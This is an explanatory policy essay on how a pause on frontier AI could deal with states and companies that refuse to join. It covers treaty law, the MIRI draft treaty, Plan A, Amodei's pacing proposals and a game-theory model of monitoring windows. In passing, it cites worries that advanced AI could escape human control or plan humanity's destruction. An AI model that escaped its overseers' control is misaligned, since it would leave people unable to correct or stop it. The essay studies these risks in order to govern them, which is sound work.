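# How a pause on frontier AI could deal with states and actors that refuse to join

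## What a pause would limit and who could refuse it

A pause on frontier AI is an agreed limit on how fast or how far developers advance the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals ask for slower development and others for a halt. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for "pacing" the frontier because development was moving faster than both government oversight and their own safety measures, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

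A persistent objection to a pause is that somebody will refuse. If the careful developers stop and the others carry on, the careful ones lose their lead and the world is no safer. This objection is serious, but a superpower that publicly rejects a treaty, a signatory with a hidden data centre and a private company each pose a different problem. In what follows, a refuser is any state or actor that does not keep to the limit, openly or in secret. The coalition is the group of states that have joined a pause and act together towards those that have not.

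### What frontier training needs

Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, large amounts of training data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), and skilled researchers. Most proposals limit the chips and data centres, which supply compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI.

Chips are easier to control than algorithms. An algorithm can spread through a paper or an employee who changes jobs, and nobody can count the copies. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of those, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Running the chips also requires a large building and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide.

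A law can also set a limit in units of compute. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run typically gets about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 2.9 million days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months, drawing something like 40 megawatts throughout. A run that large would have to be deliberate, and even a government would find it hard to carry out without leaving a record of the purchases.

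The measure becomes less reliable over time, though. Algorithms improve each year, so developers can train increasingly strong models under a fixed FLOP ceiling. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, to gain abilities that its own compute would not have produced.

There is also no agreement yet on what a ceiling should measure, so "refusing" has no exact meaning. Leicht's candidates are the capabilities of the models, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. By mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out a scheme, and the rest of the industry had said little of substance about it.

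### Why a treaty cannot simply bind everyone

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it (a non-party). Article 35 adds that such a state takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. So if every other government banned training runs above a certain size, a non-party would be as free to conduct them as before. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

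International law can sometimes bind states that haven't signed a treaty, but the ways it does so don't look promising for AI. A widespread practice can become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything, but this is usually slow, and a state that objects persistently from the beginning can exempt itself. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its resolutions, and nearly all frontier AI development happens in the United States and China.

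A state that does not consent to a pause treaty is not bound by it, but it is still exposed to how other states respond. Article 34 does not oblige a coalition to sell chips to that state, give it access to models, or open markets to it beyond what other agreements already require. Most peaceful ways of dealing with non-parties depend on the coalition's freedom to withhold these things.

The most commonly cited precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to pursue disarmament. Four states never joined: India, Pakistan and Israel, which are all nuclear-armed, though Israel does not admit it,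 and South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme. North Korea, also nuclear-armed, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Four kinds of refuser

The simplest case is a state that openly refuses to join. India refused to sign the NPT from the start and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Such a state breaks no promise and has no need to hide, so it is easy to watch. The coalition cannot demand compliance with a treaty the state never accepted, so it has to persuade the state to join or slow it down.

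Unlike a state that never joined the pause, a covert violator breaks a commitment it made, so the coalition would have every right to object, but it would first have to discover the violation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A state that never joined can also run a covert programme to hide its progress.

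A state could also join a pause and later withdraw. Treaties commonly permit this. The NPT, for example, allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Under a pause, a state could buy chips for permitted uses as a member in good standing, fill its data centres with them, give notice, and then use them for a prohibited training run. The switch may require little more than new software, whereas a uranium plant needs some time to go from making reactor fuel to making weapons material.

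The last kind of refuser is the private actor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network of dealers and workshops that sold uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea until investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. A pause treaty would apply to governments, which would have to bind their own companies and citizens through domestic law, and some governments are unable or unwilling to do that. Private refusers matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons because private companies build the frontier models. Some developers also publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download and build on these open-weight models.

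A state or company can take any of these positions, and a single government may move through several of them. North Korea, for example, misled inspectors about its plutonium in 1992, a decade before it left the treaty.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had endorsed a pause, and both had dismissed the idea when the companies raised it. Donald Trump did so within two days. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the United States needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". China's foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering". Singer attributes China's reaction partly to a fear that the United States wants to contain its economy, and thinks the reaction may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a reasonable guess,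 but Beijing said nothing during the autumn to confirm it.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit later that month. Trump said on 24 September that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). However, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi publicly urged safeguards at the White House meeting. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) notes that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

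At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue that dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both announced the agreement, China through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House version also committed the two countries to calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, which explains some odd wording in later quotations. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the working groups for keeping disputes from escalating. A pause would need a place like this to raise and answer suspicions, but neither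 the talks nor the channel limits what anyone may build.

At home, Trump preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September, he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord under which the technology would undergo internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Two remarks from November look contradictory. "I don't mind guardrails," Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which in Trump's account had no such restrictions; Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness. Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard's *Trump warns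 against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. The remarks fit together well enough if "guardrails" means safeguards that cost no speed relative to China. A pause costs speed by definition. (China does in fact regulate AI. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but those rules concern services and content and put no ceiling on training.)

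Xi met Trump in Shenzhen the same day and called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders took opposite tones, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented them as opposites, but Xi's formula contains no commitment on pace or on the size of training runs. A government could repeat it while building as fast as its chips allowed.

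The most specific result of the meeting came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said afterwards that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report does not mention this, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. In any case, it concerns the use of AI in war, which a country could restrict without slowing AI development.

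Britain has gone further in asking for common rules. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

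Burnham had cause for worry because the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even so, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated law at home. The Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, a meeting that Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists for 14 and 15 December.

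None of the four guardrails caps compute or sets a pace. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the United States or China could block the Compact, or sign it and carry on as before.

### The United States as the refuser

The events of autumn 2026 give at least as much reason to expect a refusal from the United States as from China, which is usually the focus of arguments about refusal. The US president turned down the companies' appeal and then told an international summit that the country would not allow AI to be controlled. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and some people thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Not every American developer wanted to slow down. Even a willing president would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban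 treaty in 1999.

The United States already withholds compute from China, but it does so to stay ahead in AI. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to customers in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to cut off Chinese users of offshore data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington could use the same control over chips to support a pause, but only if it wanted one.

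If the United States did not join, it would be the hardest state for the coalition to deal with, because it is home to the strongest publicly available models and to the company that designs most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make machines, chips, memory and materials that American developers cannot easily replace, so a coalition without the United States could still withhold supplies. But those governments might not withhold them from the country that most of them rely on for military protection. A third state that refused would be weaker in both models and chips, since it would have to get its chips from somebody else.

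Trump's worry about "a deep second position" is an objection about states that refuse to join, though his own government may also refuse. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. Nothing in the diplomacy of late 2026 suggests that every capable state will sign at once, and any one of them could block a plan that needs them all. The question is therefore whether those that join could maintain a slowdown despite those that don't.

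## What current proposals would do about refusers

Plans for a slowdown differ on who the main refuser would be. Two of the most detailed start with a deal between the United States and China and then address everyone else. Dario Amodei's plan starts with the democracies and treats China as the rival they have to stay ahead of. All of these plans would withhold AI chips, but from different countries and for different reasons.

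### The MIRI draft treaty

The fullest legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

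Members could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, which is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

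To make these limits enforceable, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites open to inspection within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. A violator could therefore reach the prohibited level on uninspected chips, but would have to keep one training run going for that long.

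A state outside the treaty would get hardly any AI chips. Article VI sets a presumption of denial on sales to non-parties of AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell a non-party any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A non-party could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centres, although the proposal suggests cutting off both that and access to the models if necessary.

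Chip sales between members would be allowed by default. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Article VIII also forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying equipment, even when others conduct it in another country. In an essay about states that stay out, MIRI argues that researchers who move to a non-party to continue such work should know that they risk arrest. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but each must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by those that do.

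Article XII allows force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that a state or company is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, may take "protective actions". It should first try trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyber operation, intercept or seize the chips, or disable the hardware by military means. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime.

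MIRI describes enforcement of its proposed treaty as a gradual escalation. It normally would be, but Article XII waives the milder steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The treaty is based on the fear that someone could reach superintelligence quickly, so a government that wanted to skip sanctions could probably argue that the exception applied.

The coalition could also target a non-party with a fairly modest data centre over a training run smaller than one DeepSeek has already done. Article II presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, and 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month at the rate used earlier for the California threshold. A non-party would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate against one another's protective actions.

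The enforcement provisions are much weaker against the two founders, the United States and China. They would be the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a formal finding that it had cheated.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by letting each country run its own verification effort and take protective actions without the Council's prior consent. In practice, two nuclear-armed states would police each other with intelligence agencies, sanctions and the threat of attacks on data centres. They could do most of that today. The treaty would add resident inspectors and a register of declared chips, which would give each state a better idea of where to look.

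Taiwan is an awkward case, because the treaty depends on TSMC's cooperation and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, under an agreement that also includes the United States.

### How outsiders could still undo it

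MIRI's long list of what could go wrong includes the obvious danger that a non-party builds superintelligence and makes everyone else's restraint pointless. Most of the list, though, concerns states that may never come close to building it.

Refusers also do economic damage. Members have to pay to monitor every state that stays out, which costs each member most at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the expense. Small countries with little intelligence capacity may decide that joining isn't worth it. Companies outside the coalition can also undercut those inside because they don't have to pay for compliance. Companies on both sides then have a reason to lobby their governments against membership, and more states may become reluctant to join.

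Outsiders also give members somewhere to cheat. A member could secretly move its forbidden research to a friendly non-party, and even suspicion of this would damage trust. Researchers may also move on their own. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of emigrants could greatly help a weak programme. If a non-party published a better model than any in the coalition, people inside the coalition could try to run it on chips that their governments had approved only for older models.

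Chip denial does little to restrict people or ideas, so a non-party can keep improving algorithms and hardware until a dangerous training run needs far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold a year, which would be about eightyfold over four years. That estimate comes from a period when many well-equipped laboratories were working on the problem, so an isolated state would presumably be slower. MIRI thinks such a state would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but this is a guess, since nobody has seen a country try.

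The hardest problem to fix looks to be a sudden dash by a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Members with their own chips might try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted that sabotage would work, they might leave the treaty and race as well. The agreement could then collapse even if the project never came close to succeeding.

MIRI would try to bring as many outsiders as possible into the agreement. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses and help with the cost of monitoring, while non-members would face import bans on their AI services. MIRI says the agreement can survive partial adoption, but that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips must join. The design can therefore tolerate refusal by states with few chips, but it offers much less help if a large holder refuses.

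### Plan A and compute that a rival can destroy

The other detailed plan in which China takes part is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and it recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes its terms. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, declare where their existing chips are, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies would keep training models there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it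 at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend about a decade using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would impose a halt from the first day.

The plan's main concern is cheating by the other signatory. It assumes that each side hides as many chips as it can, and estimates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to become decisive. It also predicts that the deal will eventually decay, as arms control agreements tend to, which is one reason it calls for progress to continue while the deal lasts.

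In case the deal collapses, each of the two countries would build its new data centres so that the other could destroy the compute in them, for example with kill switches that the other controls. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. A state that left would lose the capacity it had built under the deal.

It is unclear whether either side would use such a weapon. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that either side can destroy the other's compute only if it is willing to lose its own, and that the plan contains no real procedures for making decisions. These problems matter most for small violations. A government that found one undeclared server hall would be reluctant to destroy both countries' new data centres over it, so a country that wanted to cheat could keep its violations small.

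Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries instead that a false alarm could tempt either side to be the first to strike or seize data centres that are vulnerable by design. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can hide enough weapons to strike back after an attack, but these data centres can't be hidden.

The plan gives third countries only a small role. They would join later as observers without a real vote, and in return would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten presents even this as a courtesy, on the grounds that no other country could do much with AI, and describes the chip-producing countries outside China and the United States as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that the plan treats such countries as "convenient geography" when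 they are sovereign states.

Plan A also differs sharply from the MIRI draft on secrecy. The MIRI draft would forbid members to publish AI research, while Plan A would make it public so that dozens of companies could catch up with the frontier and everyone could study how the models work. A refuser would get the algorithms too. Publishing them is safe only if the refuser has very few chips to run them on, so Plan A depends even more heavily than the MIRI draft does on finding and controlling the hardware.

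### Slowing down inside a lead over China

Amodei would slow AI development without giving up America's lead. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company admits outside evaluators, who work alongside its staff and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise obstruct this. Third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

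The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was blunter about China. It restated the third step as seeking coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed legislation for American companies that refuse to slow down, with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

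Under this plan, China begins as the refuser. Chip controls hold its developers back, and the democracies use part of the resulting lead for safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) set out the premises: compute is the most important ingredient in AI, American companies develop the best chips, and the United States and its allies have limited time to use that advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

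The plan's main strength is that it needs little from Beijing. The democracies can begin immediately, without trusting a Chinese declaration or waiting for reliable inspection technology. The slowdown gains some time even if China never agrees to anything, and the democracies would have the lead in any negotiations.

But the time gained can't exceed the lead. Suppose the coalition is six months ahead and stops completely while China continues at its old speed. China draws level in six months. If the coalition instead drops to half speed, China needs a year to draw level, and by then the coalition has made six months' worth of progress in twelve months, so it has again delayed itself by six months. The delay is the same at any speed. (China might slow down as well if it relies on copying the leaders, which would help.)

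Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that estimate is still roughly right, chip controls would have to widen the gap a good deal, or China would have to slow down too.

The Chinese government had already dismissed the idea, and a plan that openly includes restricting China's access to chips makes it easier to keep suspecting that the US government mainly wants to hold China back.

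In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) concedes that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that Amodei has shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks which capabilities count as a lead, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also sees a tension in the September essay, because if advanced AI may escape human control, as Amodei warns, then building it first does not ensure that the United States will control it.

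### Withholding chips from a state you want to sign

The proposals differ most clearly in what would happen to China's chip supply on the day it agreed to slow down.

| Proposal | China's place | A state that stays out | A member that cheats | Chips for China if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Co-founder with a veto | No AI chips by default; sanctions and possibly force if it trains above the limits | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, possibly force | Yes, in monitored sites |
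| AI Futures Project | Co-founder | Can join later for data centres and a share of the wealth | The rival can destroy its new compute, at the cost of its own | Yes, in audited sites |
| Amodei | Rival, and a partner on safety where possible | China remains under chip controls | Evaluators inside the companies report breaches | No |

The MIRI draft would deny chips to states that stay out. A state could end the denial by joining and accepting inspectors, a bargain much like the NPT's. Amodei's plan uses chip denial to preserve the American lead over China, so lifting the denial when China signed would defeat the purpose. By cooperating, China would still get a slower and perhaps safer American programme, but it would have to accept second place for as long as the arrangement lasted.

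Whether China joins also affects how well denying chips works against other refusers. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC. Their chips are behind Nvidia's, but a state that could get nothing else would want them. If China stayed out of the coalition, it could supply any other refuser and would have little reason to enforce American rules. If it joined, that supply would end, and MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

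This is the strongest argument for including China from the start. China also has a plausible motive to accept, because it is behind, and a deal that holds both countries to the same ceiling would give it parity that it might not reach by racing. The United States would give up its lead in return, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose connecting the two approaches by using the threat of throttling to win a mutual deal. Roughly, a state that can slow its rival's AI progress offers not to if the rival accepts limits that bind them both. For this to work, the rival has to believe that throttling will follow if it refuses and stop if it agrees. It will be hard for Washington to convince China that throttling would stop, because it has justified its chip controls as a way of staying ahead.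 A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls would stay in place even if China signed a deal.

A coalition can deny a state chips while inviting it to join, but only if it tells the state in advance what would end the denial. The coalition also has to guard against the state breaking the deal after delivery, since chips are hard to recall once sold. The MIRI draft addresses this by sending chips to monitored sites where inspectors would stay. A coalition could release the chips in batches as each site passed inspection. Amodei's promise to maintain export controls rules out such an offer, unless he treats the promise as an opening position.

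A ban in a single country's law can do less to entice or threaten refusers. An Act of Congress such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act can bind developers in the United States and restrict what foreign companies buy from Americans or sell to them, but it can't put inspectors in Chinese data centres. On its own, it would limit American developers but not their foreign rivals, which is the situation Trump objects to.

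All of these plans also need the United States to take part, which is far from certain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. Plan A assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, as Astral Codex Ten admits. Amodei's coalition of democracies would have little AI development to slow if the American laboratories stayed out.

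## How much time a refuser leaves everyone else

Whether a refuser can ruin a slowdown depends on timing. A coalition that has stopped at some level of capability can tolerate a state that carries on, provided it can discover the work, agree on a response and carry it out before that state catches up. The slowdown survives while

catch-up time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose, for illustration, that a covert programme needs 12 months to reach the level at which the coalition stopped. Inspectors find it after five months, governments take two more to agree on a response, and the response takes three months to work. The total is ten months, which leaves the coalition two to spare. If the inspectors had needed eight months, the total would have been 13, and the programme would have reached that level before the response worked. An open refuser leaves more time because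 nobody has to find it, so deciding and acting would take only five of the 12 months.

The inequality assumes it is too late to respond once the refuser catches up. This is too strict if passing the paused frontier gives the refuser no immediate advantage. The inequality also doesn't help when the rival starts level, because there is no gap to close.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

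A rival six months behind will catch up six months after the leader stops if it keeps up its old speed. But a rival that has been learning from the leader will slow down as it finds less and less to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much this slowdown delays catching up.

In Gan's model, the leader's capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

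dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the leader's compute and x is the share used for capability research. Gan sets the exponent ε at one half, so a developer with four times the research compute advances only twice as fast. The term φ(F) represents how much current models help with research, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. If compute doubles every six months and half of it is used for research, the leader gets from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months.

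The follower's capability, F_B, grows from two sources:

dF_B/dt = a(t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, where a(t) rises with its compute. The second is diffusion, which is what the follower picks up from the leader, for example through published work, departing employees or distillation. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. It stops if the follower gets ahead.

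When the leader halts, the gap starts to close and diffusion weakens, until the follower has to cover the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. If the speed of that research were a constant a, and the gap at the halt were G, the formula would be

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

For example, a follower that is six months behind and gets four-fifths of its speed from diffusion closes half the gap in just under four months. By then it has slowed to 60 per cent of its original speed. Closing the other half takes just over eight more months, as its speed falls to 20 per cent of the original. The whole catch-up takes about 12 months, or twice the lead.

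The full calibration also lets the follower's research accelerate, but the result is similar. A follower six months behind gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, it would need to put only 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The earlier conclusion about Amodei's plan, that the delay could not exceed the lead, therefore holds only for a rival that doesn't depend on the leader. But the gap still shrinks during a slowdown, and a leader moving just fast enough to stay in front would have almost no time to react if something went wrong.

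### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their data centres can keep growing. Gan assumes that compute continues to double every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips with which to close the same gap. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. The ten-month response in the illustration would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

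Gan then asks how long two governments would choose to keep complying. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both pay for monitoring, which uncovers violations at some average rate. If it uncovers the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0.

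A country that cheats is therefore betting that it can stay hidden until the response window closes. As the window shrinks, monitors have to detect cheating faster to deter it, and faster detection costs more. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring price Gan assumes, the arrangement needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and the window falls below that in month 18.9.

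The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change to Gan's main example | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month instead of none | 12.0 | 14.8 |
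| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer, and so more valuable, but does not change the gain from cheating. The pause in the example lasts 36 months and does not break down at month 31.8. After that month, a secret programme could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The follower with equal compute is still six months behind, but it can close the gap without diffusion. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the two countries would pay for only if monitoring were cheaper.

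"Supportable" is a weak standard, however. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a secret programme would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. Countries would be deterred only because the gain from cheating is modest compared with the loss from a renewed race. The most monitoring that either country would pay for would give slightly less than an even chance of catching a violation in time, even at the start of the pause, when the window is longest. A government that believed a successful violation would be fatal would want far better odds.

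### What Gan assumes

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to fit them. The 81 per cent follows from those judgements and has not been measured, and none of these dates is a forecast. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, the simpler constant-speed formula would put diffusion at 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

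Gan also chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Findings in the game are always true and public, so there are no false alarms. A government that starts cheating can't stop, and the two sides never renegotiate. Gan notes that allowing repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while allowing false or private findings could make it harder.

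The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as well, and a 12-month burst by the leader would be decisive, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4.

A more basic assumption is that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the cheating would not have been decisive.

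The threat to restart may not be believable either. The game's payoffs reflect fairly mild risks, but the AI Futures Project scenario used to calibrate it implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

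Whatever the payoffs, the window shrinks whenever a potential cheater's usable compute keeps growing and the capability gap does not. How fast it shrinks is another assumption.

### How far behind China is

Researchers can only roughly measure the lag between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is the group's most direct comparison of the two countries, but its data end in December 2025.

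Estimates for 2026 fall in a similar range. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship in a public ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, but *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, put the model at least four months behind and most likely six. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. Gan's assumption of six months is reasonable given these figures.

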